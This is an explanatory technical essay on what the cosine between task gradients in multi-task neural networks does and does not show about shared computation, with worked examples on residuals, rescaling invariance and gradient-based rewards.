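# Gradient alignment between tasks as a measure of shared computation in multi-task networks

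## What a multi-task network shares, and what a task gradient is

Multi-task learning means training one model on several prediction tasks at once. In a neural network, the tasks usually share a set of weights, which training adjusts for all of them together. Gradient alignment between tasks measures how similar in direction the weight changes that would help each task are. Researchers compute it to find tasks that interfere with each other and to decide which tasks to put in the same network. Some also take it as evidence that two tasks use the same computation inside the network, which is a much stronger claim and needs more support.

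One of the datasets used in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?* (Mueller, Dredze and Andrews, 2024) is CelebA, which has 160,000 pictures of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. Suppose a network has two tasks, predicting whether the person in a photograph is smiling and predicting whether their mouth is open. The photograph first goes through a trunk, a stack of layers whose weights (the shared parameters) both tasks use. The trunk turns the pixels into a list of numbers called the representation. Each task then has its own head, a small set of weights that turns the representation into that task's prediction. We write $\theta$ for the trunk's weights, and $\phi_S$ and $\phi_M$ for the weights of the smile head and the mouth head.

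### Losses, gradients and conflict

A loss is a number that measures how wrong the predictions are, averaged over a batch of photographs. The smile task has loss $L_S(\theta, \phi_S)$ and the mouth task has loss $L_M(\theta, \phi_M)$. The gradient of a loss is a list that gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training lowers the loss by moving the weights a small step against the gradient.

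The smile loss does not depend on $\phi_M$, and the mouth loss does not depend on $\phi_S$, so the tasks can affect each other only through the trunk. A task gradient is therefore the gradient of one task's loss with respect to the trunk's weights alone:

$$g_S = \nabla_\theta L_S, \qquad g_M = \nabla_\theta L_M$$

The simplest form of joint training adds the losses, so each step changes the trunk by $-\eta\,(g_S + g_M)$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

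To compare two task gradients, multiply them entry by entry and add up the products. The result is the inner product $g_S \cdot g_M$, and it has a direct meaning. If the trunk takes a small step for the smile task only, the mouth loss changes by about $-\eta\, g_S \cdot g_M$, so a positive inner product means that the smile step also helps the mouth task. Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients removes their size and leaves the gradient cosine:

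$$\cos(g_S, g_M) = \frac{g_S \cdot g_M}{\lVert g_S\rVert\,\lVert g_M\rVert}$$

The cosine between two task gradients runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction). In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define two gradients as conflicting when their cosine is negative, and this has become the common definition.

Suppose, for example, that the trunk has only two weights and $g_S = (3, 4)$, which has length 5. If $g_M = (4, 3)$, the inner product is 24 and the cosine is 0.96, so a small step for either task lowers the other task's loss nearly as much as its own. If $g_M = (-4, 3)$, the inner product is zero, and a small step for the smile task barely changes the mouth loss. If $g_M = (-4, -3)$, the cosine is −0.96, and a small step for either task alone raises the other's loss.

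Even in that last case, joint training does not have to hurt either task. The sum of the two gradients is $(-1, 1)$, and its inner product with each of them is 1, so a small joint step still lowers both losses, though much more slowly than in the aligned case, where the inner product is 49. A joint step can harm one task when the gradients differ in length. If the mouth gradient is ten times longer, $(-40, -30)$, the sum becomes $(-37, -26)$, and a step against it lowers the mouth loss but raises the smile loss. Mueller and colleagues distinguish directional conflict (a wide angle between task gradients), which the cosine measures, from magnitude conflict (a large difference in their lengths), which it does not, though the literature often conflates the two.

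The cosine between two tasks' gradients also depends on the current weights. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a single weight $\theta$ and the two losses $(\theta - 10)^2$ and $\theta^2$. At $\theta = -20$ the gradients are −60 and −40, and the cosine is 1. At $\theta = 5$ they are −10 and 10, and the cosine is −1. The gradients have opposite signs when $\theta$ is between 0 and 10, and the same sign outside that range. A claim that two tasks conflict is therefore incomplete unless it specifies when in training the cosine was measured.

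### Transfer

Practitioners usually want to know whether joint training helps. Transfer is the change in a task's performance on unseen data when a network is trained on it jointly with other tasks instead of alone. It is positive if performance improves and negative if it gets worse.

Mueller and colleagues built a small test case that produces both positive and negative transfer. They split FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, into two halves of 25,000 images and treated each half as a separate task. They made a third task by scrambling the labels of the second half. The first half showed positive transfer when trained alongside the second half, and negative transfer when trained alongside the scrambled version.

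The cosine describes one moment of training, usually on training data, while transfer compares finished networks on data they have not seen. Any link between them has to be established by experiment, because it does not follow from their definitions.

### Three meanings of "shared computation"

"Shared computation" can mean that two tasks use the same weights. This is always true in a trunk, because every photograph passes through all of $\theta$ on its way to both heads, even if the second task is to predict a coin toss. The gradient cosine can only be computed over shared weights, so it cannot be evidence that the tasks share them.

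It can also mean that both tasks rely on the same internal features. A feature here is a property of the input that the representation encodes, such as the curve of the lips. Both heads might use that curve, or the smile head might depend on creases around the eyes and the mouth head on the dark gap between the lips, with each giving almost no weight to the feature the other uses. The second case is possible even with a common trunk. Caruana (1997) noted in *Multitask Learning* that some units in a shared layer can specialise in one or a few tasks, while the other tasks' connections to those units stay small.

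An earlier experiment shows that a network trained on the sum of its task gradients can end up with either shared or separate solutions. In *Learning Many Related Tasks at the Same Time With Backpropagation*, Caruana constructed two tasks, the first solvable by A or B and the second by A or C, and gave the network enough capacity to solve them separately. When neither task was biased toward one of its solutions, joint training usually brought both to A. He then biased the first task strongly toward B. The second task still had no bias between A and C, yet it usually ended up at C. Caruana explains that the summed gradient creates a "tide" in the shared layer, so the first task's pull away from A carried the second along with it.

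The strongest meaning is shared mechanism, where both tasks causally depend on the same components inside the network and those components do the same job for each. For the curve of the lips, this means that an identifiable part of the trunk must compute the curve, and damaging that part must hurt both tasks because both lose the curve. This requires more than the curve being available to both heads.

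Caruana partly tested this in 1997. He trained one network with 64 hidden units on 120 artificial functions of the form "if A is greater than one half then B, else C", with the letters drawn from six input variables. He then measured how sensitive each output was to each hidden unit and compared these sensitivities across functions. Functions with more variables in common depended more on the same units, and functions with no variables in common tended slightly to use different ones. Sharing the variable in the "if" condition mattered more than sharing the others.

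This is better evidence about the inside of a network than a gradient cosine, because it measures what the outputs depend on. It still doesn't show whether a component does the same job for both tasks. A single unit might respond to both A and D, with one output using it for A and another using it for D. Both outputs would then be sensitive to the unit without sharing a subroutine. Establishing that they share one requires interventions on the components, such as ablation (removing or silencing a component to see which tasks get worse), and some account of what the component computes.

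Tasks that use a common trunk share its weights by design, so saying that two tasks share computation is informative only if it means they use the same features or mechanism.

### From joint training to gradient measures

The case for joint training predates the measurement of angles between task gradients. Caruana (1993) proposed collecting extra training signals from related tasks as an alternative to writing expert knowledge into a learner by hand. By 1997 he had results on several problems. In one, a network learned to steer from simulated images of a road while also predicting eight other things, such as the position of the road's edges. Its steering error was about 16% lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone. When Caruana shuffled the extra tasks' labels among the training examples, which kept their overall distribution but broke their relation to steering, the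 advantage disappeared. He attributed the benefits to task gradients being summed at the shared layer. He also conceded that nobody had an adequate definition of "related" tasks, and warned against inferring relatedness from benefit, because an extra output of pure noise sometimes improves the other outputs by keeping the network from overfitting.

Du and colleagues used the gradient cosine during training to decide when an auxiliary task is useful to the main task, the only one that matters in their setting. Their rule adds the auxiliary gradient to the update when its cosine with the main gradient is at least zero, and drops it otherwise. To test whether the cosine tracks relatedness in the ordinary sense, they paired classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Closely related pairs, such as Siberian husky and malamute, gave higher cosines than distant pairs, such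 as traffic light and rock python, whose cosines were mostly negative. However, at a cosine of exactly 1 the auxiliary task only makes the step longer, and they suggest that most of the benefit comes from gradients that agree only in part.

In 2020, researchers turned to conflict between task gradients as an obstacle to training. Yu and colleagues proposed using a projection to remove the conflicting part of each task gradient before the update. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Harnessing Transference in Multi-Task Learning*, measured how much one task's loss falls after a trial step along another task's gradient, which is more direct than checking whether the two gradients point the same way. They named this quantity transference and later renamed it inter-task affinity, partly because "transference" already has a meaning in psychotherapy. *Efficiently Identifying Task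 Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* (Fifty, Amid and colleagues, 2021) gives a fuller treatment and uses the affinity to divide tasks among several networks. One of its tests uses nine CelebA attributes as the tasks.

### Conflict as a problem and conflict as a signal

Researchers have interpreted a negative cosine between task gradients in two ways. The first interpretation is that conflict is a fault in the optimisation, which an algorithm should repair. New algorithms for this keep appearing, including a recent one in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026). That paper's simplified model of training suggests that conflicts get harder to resolve as the number of tasks grows.

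The case for repairing gradient conflict is weaker than the number of repair methods might suggest. Yu and colleagues themselves say that conflict is harmful only when the gradients also differ greatly in length and the loss surface curves sharply. They argue that the curvature makes a step help the dominant task less, and harm the other more, than expected from the gradients. When Mueller and colleagues varied the amount of conflict affecting a task, more conflict went with worse optimisation but had little or no correlation with performance on unseen data.

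*Multi-Task Learning for Metal Alloy Property Prediction* (2025) describes a network that learned to predict hardness together with electrical resistivity. As the resistivity data grew from 5,000 to 52,388 samples, the share of variance in hardness that the network explained fell from 0.87 to 0.67. Gradient conflict was the suspected cause, but the measured cosines between task gradients were close to zero, with only a slightly negative value for resistivity and hardness. When two tasks' gradients are orthogonal, a small step along one leaves the other task's loss almost unchanged. By the end there were about 65 resistivity samples for every hardness sample, so the data imbalance seems a more likely cause than gradient conflict.

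On the second reading, the cosine carries information about the tasks, and removing conflict discards that information. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, write that earlier work treats conflicts as problems to "resolve", whereas they propose to "interpret" them. They take a positive cosine to indicate shared mechanisms, a negative one to indicate competing demands, and a value near zero to indicate independence, provided that both tasks have labels for the same inputs. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (2026) similarly criticizes the repair methods for acting only after conflict has appeared. It asks instead at what point one shared representation stops being enough for all the tasks.

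"A signal about the tasks" could mean several things, however. Zhang and Cheng work mainly with molecular properties, and their main check compares gradient cosines with the correlations between the measured properties. The match is often good, with coefficients from 0.61 to 0.94 across seven datasets. But label correlations come from the data. Smiling and an open mouth may occur together in photographs whether or not any network detects them with the same components, so agreement with label correlations does not establish a shared mechanism. The signal may also reflect the format of the tasks rather than their content. In language models, *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) finds that gradients align between datasets with the same answer format and are close to orthogonal when the formats differ. Fifty and colleagues similarly warned in 2021 that people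 could mistake their own measure, affinity, for "task similarity" and draw unfounded conclusions, especially when the predicted attributes are sensitive ones such as race or religion.

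## What the agreement of two gradients is made of

The gradient cosine reduces two gradients, often with millions of entries each, to one number, and quite different properties of a network can produce the same number. For a single layer, the inner product behind the cosine splits exactly into factors. These factors show how much of the agreement comes from the features the tasks use, and how much comes from their current errors or the scale of the weights.

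### The effect of one small step

The inner product predicts the effect of a small step because a loss behaves almost like a straight slope near the current trunk weights $\theta$. If the weights move by a small amount $d$, the mouth loss changes by about $g_M \cdot d$. A smile step has $d = -\eta\, g_S$, so

$$L_M(\theta - \eta g_S) - L_M(\theta) = -\eta\, g_S \cdot g_M + O(\eta^2)$$

The last term is the effect of curvature, which shrinks with the square of the step size but can matter at ordinary step sizes. The first term is symmetric, so a smile step lowers the mouth loss by as much as a mouth step of the same $\eta$ lowers the smile loss. The inner product therefore cannot reveal help that goes only one way. A joint step changes the mouth loss by about $-\eta(\lVert g_M\rVert^2 + g_S \cdot g_M)$, where the first part comes from the mouth task's gradient and the second from the smile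 task's.

Researchers who trace a model's behaviour back to its training data use the same expansion for pairs of examples. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) defines the influence of a training example on a test example as the total fall in the test example's loss over the steps that use the training example. In practice, people approximate this by summing gradient inner products at saved checkpoints, typically 3 to 20 according to *Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2024). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate. Comparing task gradients at only selected checkpoints may also give a less accurate result.

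The result also assumes plain gradient descent. Many networks train with Adam, an optimiser that averages past gradients and divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradient. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives the first-order change in loss under Adam as the inner product of one task's gradient with the other task's actual update. This change can differ in sign from the change under plain gradient descent. Suppose $g_S = (3, 1)$ and $g_M = (1, -2)$. Their inner product is 1, so a plain smile step lowers the mouth loss. But on its first step, Adam moves every weight by the same amount against the sign of its gradient. The smile step is then proportional to $-(1, 1)$, which raises the mouth loss.

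Ding and colleagues also estimated how much each training example contributes to a model, once under plain gradient descent and once under Adam. The two sets of values had a correlation of only 0.06. The estimates come from retraining on random subsets of the data, so they reflect sampling noise and the whole course of training as well as the difference between single steps. The same concern still applies to tasks, because the raw inner product of two task gradients predicts the effect of a plain gradient descent step, which differs from the step Adam takes.

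### One layer and one example

A linear layer multiplies the activations $a$ from the layer below by a weight matrix $W$ to give $z = Wa$. The backward signal $\delta$ is the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the entries of $z$. The weight $W_{kl}$ connects input $l$ to output $k$, so raising it by a small $\varepsilon$ raises $z_k$ by $\varepsilon a_l$ and the loss by about $\delta_k\, \varepsilon\, a_l$. The derivative for that weight is therefore $\delta_k a_l$, and the gradient for the whole layer is the matrix of these products, $\delta a^\top$.

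Now take a second gradient $\delta' a'^\top$ for the same layer. Multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up gives

$$\sum_{k,l} \delta_k a_l\, \delta'_k a'_l = \Big(\sum_k \delta_k \delta'_k\Big)\Big(\sum_l a_l a'_l\Big) = (\delta \cdot \delta')\,(a \cdot a')$$

The inner product of the two gradients is therefore the inner product of the backward signals times the inner product of the activations. The length of $\delta a^\top$ is $\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert$, so the cosine in this layer is also a product of two cosines, one between the backward signals and one between the activations. Unlike the cosines, the inner products add up across layers.

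This identity makes it possible to compare the gradients of examples in a batch without storing each one, which would take one number per weight per example. The factorised form needs only the activations and backward signals, which training computes anyway. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) calls this the "ghost dot-product" and obtains the inner products of all pairs in a batch from a single backward pass. The gradient of a text of $T$ tokens is a sum of $T$ products, so the method compares every token of one text with every token of the other. This saves memory as long as $2T^2$ is smaller than the number of weights in the layer, which allows up to 2,896 tokens per text for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

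If both tasks have labels for the same photograph, as in CelebA, then $a = a'$ in every layer of the trunk. The activation factor becomes $\lVert a\rVert^2$, which is positive for any pair of tasks, so the backward signals alone determine the sign of the agreement. Activations matter more when the photographs differ. Even then they are often biased towards agreement, because many networks pass their activations through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and two lists without negative entries cannot have a negative overlap.

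The amount of overlap varies with depth. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) measured the average gradient cosine between different test examples in each layer of an image classifier. It was 0.035 in the first layer, then 0.075 and 0.21, and 0.23 in the last, an increase the paper attributes to the activations of different examples having more in common in the last layer. The paper recommends using the first layer to trace influence because opposing gradients cancel less there. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) argues that cancellation is an unreliable way to choose a layer and proves that including weights with high cancellation can improve influence estimates. Regardless of which layer is best for tracing influence, a cosine of 0.2 would be unusually high in the first layer of that classifier but ordinary in its last, so a cosine between tasks means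 little unless we know which layers were used to compute it.

### The residual and the reading direction

The backward signal itself has two parts. Let the last layer of the trunk produce the representation $h = Wa$, and let the smile head be linear, with prediction $f_S = v_S \cdot h$. The list $v_S$ is the head's reading direction: changes to $h$ at right angles to it leave the smile prediction as it was. With the squared loss $\tfrac12 (f_S - y_S)^2$, where $y_S$ is the target, the loss rises with the prediction at a rate equal to the residual $r_S = f_S - y_S$. The prediction in turn rises with $h_k$ at the rate $v_{S,k}$. Multiplying the two rates gives

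$$\delta_S = r_S\, v_S$$

For yes-or-no labels and the usual cross-entropy loss, the form is the same, and the residual is the predicted probability minus the label. In earlier layers, the reading direction is the direction in that layer's output that raises the prediction fastest. Backpropagation computes this direction by working backwards from the prediction through the later layers.

For one photograph and the last trunk layer, the inner product between the tasks is therefore

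$$g_S \cdot g_M = r_S\, r_M\,(v_S \cdot v_M)\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

Only $v_S \cdot v_M$ compares what the two heads take from the representation. As an illustration, let the layer's input be $a = (1, 2)$, let the reading directions be $v_S = (1, 0)$ and $v_M = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let the residuals be 0.5 and 0.4. The two gradients are

$$g_S = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g_M = \begin{pmatrix} 0.24 & 0.48 \\ 0.32 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}$$

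Their inner product is $0.12 + 0.48 = 0.6$ and the product of their lengths is 1, so the cosine is 0.6, which is also the cosine between the reading directions. If the mouth target moves from 0.4 below the prediction to 0.4 above it, the residual becomes −0.4, every entry of $g_M$ changes sign, and the cosine becomes −0.6. By the usual definition the tasks have gone from agreement to conflict, even though only a label has changed and the weights, the activations and both predictions are the same.

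On a single example, the size of the residual does not affect the cosine. If the mouth residual is 0.04 instead of 0.4, the cosine is still 0.6, because dividing by the length of the gradient cancels the residual's size.

### From one example to a batch

A task gradient is an average over many photographs, and averaging comes before the division by length. For a batch of $n$ photographs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each task gradient is the average of its residuals times the gradients of its predictions, so

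$$g_S \cdot g_M = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\sum_{q=1}^{n} r_S(x_p)\, r_M(x_q)\, K_{SM}(x_p, x_q), \qquad K_{SM}(x_p, x_q) = \nabla_\theta f_S(x_p)\cdot \nabla_\theta f_M(x_q)$$

The sum runs over all pairs, including pairs of different photographs. $K_{SM}$ measures how far the mouth prediction on one photograph moves if training pushes up the smile prediction on another. The table of these values is the network's neural tangent kernel. The kernel contains no targets or residuals, so the formula separates how the weights couple the network's predictions from the network's current errors.

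Residuals can bring the cosine between two tasks' gradients to zero even when their heads are perfectly coupled. Suppose two photographs have activations of the same length with no overlap, and both heads read the trunk in the same direction. If the smile residuals are 0.5 and −0.5 and the mouth residuals are both 0.5, the first photograph contributes as much agreement as the second contributes conflict, so the cosine is exactly zero.

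Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, use the kernel without residuals to define how similar two inputs are to a network. They take the smallest weight change that raises the prediction on one input by a given amount and measure how much it raises the prediction on the other. For a network without repeated weights, they prove that if two inputs give identical prediction gradients, then the activations the prediction depends on are identical too. This is about as strong a link between gradients and internal computation as the mathematics provides, but it does not carry over to tasks. The theorem compares two inputs using one output, whereas two tasks on the same photograph have the same trunk activations whatever their gradients are. The theorem also requires the gradients to be exactly equal. In convolutional networks, which apply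 the same weights at many positions in an image, even equal gradients guarantee only that certain weighted averages over positions agree.

### Tasks the network has already solved

A task's gradient approaches zero as its residuals do, whatever parts of the trunk the task depends on. Suppose the smile head and the mouth head both rely on the same detector for the curve of the lips, and the network already predicts smiles almost perfectly. Destroying the detector would ruin both tasks, but the smile task produces almost no gradient because no small change to the detector would lower its loss by much. Even for two identical copies of one task, the cosine is undefined once the network fits both exactly, because both gradients are zero.

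In practice, the gradient is usually not exactly zero and reflects whatever the network still gets wrong. Suppose a batch has 1,000 photographs. The smile residual is 0.001 in size on 990 of them, and the other ten have wrong labels and residuals of 0.9. The absolute residuals add up to about 1 for the correctly labelled photographs and 9 for the mislabelled ones, so the direction of the smile gradient depends mostly on the ten mislabelled photographs. Charpiat and colleagues make this point about noisy labels in general, noting that at the end of training the gradient of the loss with respect to the output points in random directions because only the noise is left to fit.

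Dividing each example's gradient by its length before averaging would stop a few examples from dominating the average. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) describes this remedy for the inner product, which overstates the influence of training examples with unusually large gradients. The division removes the size of each residual but keeps its sign, so an example with a wrong label still shifts the average in the wrong direction.

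Charpiat and colleagues compare gradients of the predictions, which removes the residuals and works on solved tasks. But for a pair of tasks, the sign of the cosine then depends on an arbitrary choice of which answer counts as "yes", a problem the loss gradient does not have. If someone redefines the smile task as predicting "not smiling", the reading direction and the residual both change sign, so their product, the backward signal, stays the same. The gradient of the prediction does not include the residual, so its cosine with the mouth task changes sign.

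### Equal outputs from different weights

The remaining factors depend on how the network stores its features, and a network can store the same features in many ways. If a ReLU unit's incoming weights shrink to a third, so does its activation, and tripling its outgoing weights cancels the change. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) notes that, for a single unit with incoming weights $u$ and outgoing weight $v$, the pairs $(u, v)$ and $(\lambda u, v/\lambda)$ implement the same function for every positive $\lambda$. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) explains that the same holds for every hidden unit of a layered ReLU network, provided the unit's bias (a constant added to its input) scales with the incoming weights. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) shows that rescalings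 of different units can be combined in any order.

The gradients do change, as a small example shows. The trunk's last layer has two ReLU units, both active (with positive input), and two tasks use their outputs. The first task's head adds the outputs, with weights $(1, 1)$, and the second task's head takes their difference, with weights $(1, -1)$. The two tasks have equal residuals. For an input $a$ to the layer, the gradient for each unit's incoming weights is the residual times the head's weight on that unit times $a$. The backward signals are therefore proportional to $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, and the cosine between the two tasks' gradients is 0.

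Now divide the first unit's incoming weights by 3 and multiply its outgoing weights by 3. Both predictions are unchanged on every input. The head weights are now $(3, 1)$ and $(3, -1)$, whose inner product is 8 and whose squared lengths are both 10, so the cosine is 0.8. Rescaling the other way gives head weights of $(\tfrac13, 1)$ and $(\tfrac13, -1)$ and a cosine of −0.8. In general, multiplying the first unit's outgoing weights by $c$ and dividing its incoming weights by $c$ gives

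$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{c^2 - 1}{c^2 + 1}$$

which takes every value between −1 and 1 as $c$ varies. The same two tasks, computed by the same function, can appear to be nearly identical, unrelated or in severe conflict.

The value 0.8 correctly predicts the effect of the next step, since after the rescaling a small step on the first task does lower the second task's loss. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, makes the general point that rescaling leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged but alters how gradient descent changes that function. However, 0.8 cannot describe the function the trunk computes, because the same function can equally well give 0 or −0.8.

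The effect on training can be large. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, considers eight ReLU units that start with the same input direction and each contribute an eighth of the output. If they all divide their scale between incoming and outgoing weights in the same way, they all learn the target feature and share it equally. If one unit instead has a large outgoing weight relative to its incoming weights, and the other seven have the reverse, that unit learns the feature alone and the others' contributions vanish. The network's starting function and final function are the same in both cases. Wang's proof assumes normally distributed inputs, a single feature to learn and very small steps. In that setting, the imbalance between a unit's outgoing and incoming weights stays constant under idealised continuous training, so a choice made at initialisation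 would still affect the gradients at the end.

The mechanism also matters for solved tasks. As the favoured unit fits the target, the residual shrinks, and so does the gradient that would have led the other seven units to learn the same feature.

Several corrections for scale exist. The survey describes one from 2015 that replaces individual weights with the products of weights along each path from input to output, where the two scale factors cancel. For comparing gradients, a more direct option comes from Kim, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-invariant Bayesian Neural Networks with Connectivity Tangent Kernel*. They multiply each entry of a prediction's gradient by the corresponding weight before taking inner products. If a rescaling triples a weight, the derivative for that weight falls to a third, so the product does not change:

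$$\tilde K_{SM}(x_p, x_q) = \sum_{m} \theta_m^2\, \frac{\partial f_S(x_p)}{\partial \theta_m}\, \frac{\partial f_M(x_q)}{\partial \theta_m}$$

Suppose the input in the two-unit illustration is $(1, 2)$ and both units start with incoming weights $(1, 1)$. The corrected gradients of the two predictions are then $(1, 2, 1, 2)$ and $(1, 2, -1, -2)$, and their cosine is 0. Rescaling in either direction changes neither the corrected gradients nor their cosine. Each entry in a corrected gradient is the amount that one connection adds to the prediction.

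Kim and colleagues designed this kernel for bounding generalisation error and calibrating a network's uncertainty, so whether it is useful for comparing tasks is an open question. Its invariance also covers only changes that rescale weights one by one. If the representation is linear, with no ReLU before the heads, an engineer can apply any invertible matrix to it and undo the change in the heads. In the earlier example, one such matrix turns the reading directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ into $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the cosine falls from 0.6 to 0 without changing either prediction. Charpiat and colleagues suggest natural gradients, which measure a change of weights by its effect on the network's output, as a way to get broader invariance under re-parametrisation, but these take a lot of computation for a large trunk.

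### The factorisation in Gradient-Aligned Reward

Language models have the same structure at their output. At each position $t$ in the text, the last layer multiplies a hidden state $h_t$ by a matrix $W_o$ to score every token in the vocabulary as the possible next one. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su et al., 2026) uses gradients at this layer to set rewards when training models on mathematics problems. An automatic checker marks each solution right or wrong, so it gives all correct solutions the same reward. The paper's method, Gradient-Aligned Reward (GAR), adds a bonus for correct solutions whose gradients resemble the gradient of an expert's written solution.

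The residual is now a list $\delta_t$, the predicted probabilities minus a list with a 1 at the token that actually comes next and zeros elsewhere. For a model's solution $y$ with $T_y$ tokens and an expert solution $e$ with $T_e$ tokens, the inner product of the output-layer gradients is exactly

$$\langle g^y, g^e\rangle = \frac{1}{T_y T_e}\sum_{t,s} (\delta^y_t \cdot \delta^e_s)(h^y_t \cdot h^e_s)$$

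This is the batch formula again, with pairs of tokens in place of pairs of photographs. Zheng and colleagues then prove a simpler form in terms of averages over each solution, marked with bars:

$$\langle g^y, g^e\rangle = (\bar\delta^y \cdot \bar\delta^e)(\bar h^y \cdot \bar h^e) + O\big(B_h^2 \kappa_y \kappa_e + B_\delta(\kappa_y + \kappa_e)B_h\big)$$

Here $B_\delta$ and $B_h$ are upper bounds on the lengths of the average residuals and hidden states, and $\kappa_y$ and $\kappa_e$ bound how far any one token's residual lies from its solution's average. The second part of the printed remainder seems to be missing a factor of $B_h$, since it grows linearly with the hidden states while everything else grows quadratically. The appendix derives $\kappa_y B_\delta B_h^2$ for a term of this kind, and direct calculation also gives a factor of $B_h^2$. The average of $\delta_t h_t^\top$ over a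 solution equals $\bar\delta\,\bar h^\top$ plus the covariance between residuals and hidden states. If $B_h$ also bounds how far hidden states lie from their average, multiplying out two such sums bounds the remainder by $B_h^2\big(\kappa_y\kappa_e + B_\delta(\kappa_y + \kappa_e)\big)$.

The theorem guarantees a small remainder only if the residuals on all tokens of a solution are nearly alike, and in real text they probably are not, because the correct token keeps changing. Suppose two solutions have 100 tokens each, and within each solution the residuals have length 0.7 and are at right angles to one another. The average residual then has length 0.07, and each token's residual is about 0.7 away from it, so the bound on the remainder is more than a hundred times the largest possible value of the main term. The double sum is still exact, and the true remainder may be much smaller than its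 bound, but in such a case the theorem does not guarantee that the product of averages describes the gradient's direction.

Zheng and colleagues interpret the product form as requiring two solutions to agree in both their prediction errors and their activations, and they support this with a small comparison of solution methods. Their argument has a gap, because the product is also positive when both overlaps are negative.

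GAR's actual score also differs from the cosine in the theorem. To save computation, GAR backpropagates each residual to the hidden state, multiplies the result entry by entry with $h_t$, averages over tokens, and takes the cosine between these shorter vectors. According to a second theorem, the score and the true gradient cosine agree up to constant factors that depend on how unevenly $W_o$ stretches directions, plus a term for the spread of the residuals. A two-dimensional example contradicts the lower bound. Suppose $W_o$ preserves lengths and angles, so that the factors equal 1, and take two one-token solutions with the hidden state $(2, 1)$ and residuals that become $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ at the hidden state. The residuals are at right angles, so the gradient cosine is 0. The vectors in GAR's score are $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$, and their cosine is 0.6.

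Unlike the plain gradient cosine, the score does not change if an entry of the hidden state triples and the matching column of $W_o$ shrinks to a third, because the product of signal and activation stays the same. The correction by Kim and colleagues works similarly. When Zheng and colleagues removed the activation weighting and used raw gradients, the bonus still helped with one reinforcement learning algorithm but slightly hurt with another. They suggest that the raw signal is noisy and sensitive to the optimiser. Sensitivity to scale could also explain the result, and their experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

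## Computing the cosine between two task gradients

To compute a gradient cosine, we hold the network's weights fixed, run a batch of examples through the trunk and both heads, and backpropagate each task's loss separately, clearing the stored gradients in between. We then join each task's gradients for the trunk's weights into one vector and take the cosine of the two vectors. The result depends heavily on which weights and examples we include and how we average over the examples.

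Each loss should contain only the task's prediction error. Many training scripts add a penalty on large weights, and the gradient of that penalty points along $\theta$ whatever the task. If both losses include the penalty, their gradients share this component, and the cosine can be positive for tasks that have nothing in common.

### Which weights to include

The gradients should exclude the heads' weights. Neither task's loss depends on the other task's head, so including the heads makes both gradients longer without changing their inner product, which pushes the cosine towards zero. Language models often have no separate heads, but their input and output layers cause a related problem. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* leaves out the tables that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into token scores, because otherwise two datasets' gradients could align simply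 because their answers use the same words.

Within the trunk, one can compute a single cosine over all the weights or one for each layer. The two are related by

$$\cos(g_A, g_B) = \sum_{l} \frac{\lVert g_A^{l}\rVert\,\lVert g_B^{l}\rVert}{\lVert g_A\rVert\,\lVert g_B\rVert}\,\cos(g_A^{l}, g_B^{l})$$

where $g_A^l$ is the part of task A's gradient that belongs to layer $l$. Layers with long gradients dominate the sum. Suppose a trunk has two layers. In one, both gradients have length 10 and a cosine of 0.5. In the other, both have length 1 and a cosine of −0.9. The cosine for the whole trunk is $(50 - 0.9)/101 \approx 0.49$, with no sign of the severe conflict in the second layer. The whole-trunk value is the right one for predicting the effect of a plain gradient step on all the weights. The layer values are better for finding where two tasks agree, and they cost nothing extra once the gradients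 are available.

### A cheaper substitute at the trunk's output

For a large trunk, it is tempting to stop the backward pass at the representation $h$ and compare the backward signals $\delta_S$ and $\delta_M$ there. This requires backpropagating only through the heads. To see what it leaves out, let $J$ be the table of rates at which each entry of $h$ changes with each trunk weight. For one photograph, the chain rule gives $g_S = J^\top \delta_S$ and $g_M = J^\top \delta_M$, so

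$$g_S \cdot g_M = \delta_S^\top\, J J^\top\, \delta_M$$

The substitute replaces $JJ^\top$ with the identity matrix. For a single photograph and the last linear layer, this gives the correct cosine, because $JJ^\top$ is $\lVert a\rVert^2$ times the identity. For the whole trunk, the cosine can have the wrong sign. For example, suppose a trunk has two weights, its outputs are $h_1 = \theta_1$ and $h_2 = 2\theta_2$, and the backward signals are $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -0.5)$. The cosine between the backward signals is 0.32, but the cosine between the weight gradients, $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -1)$, is −0.32.

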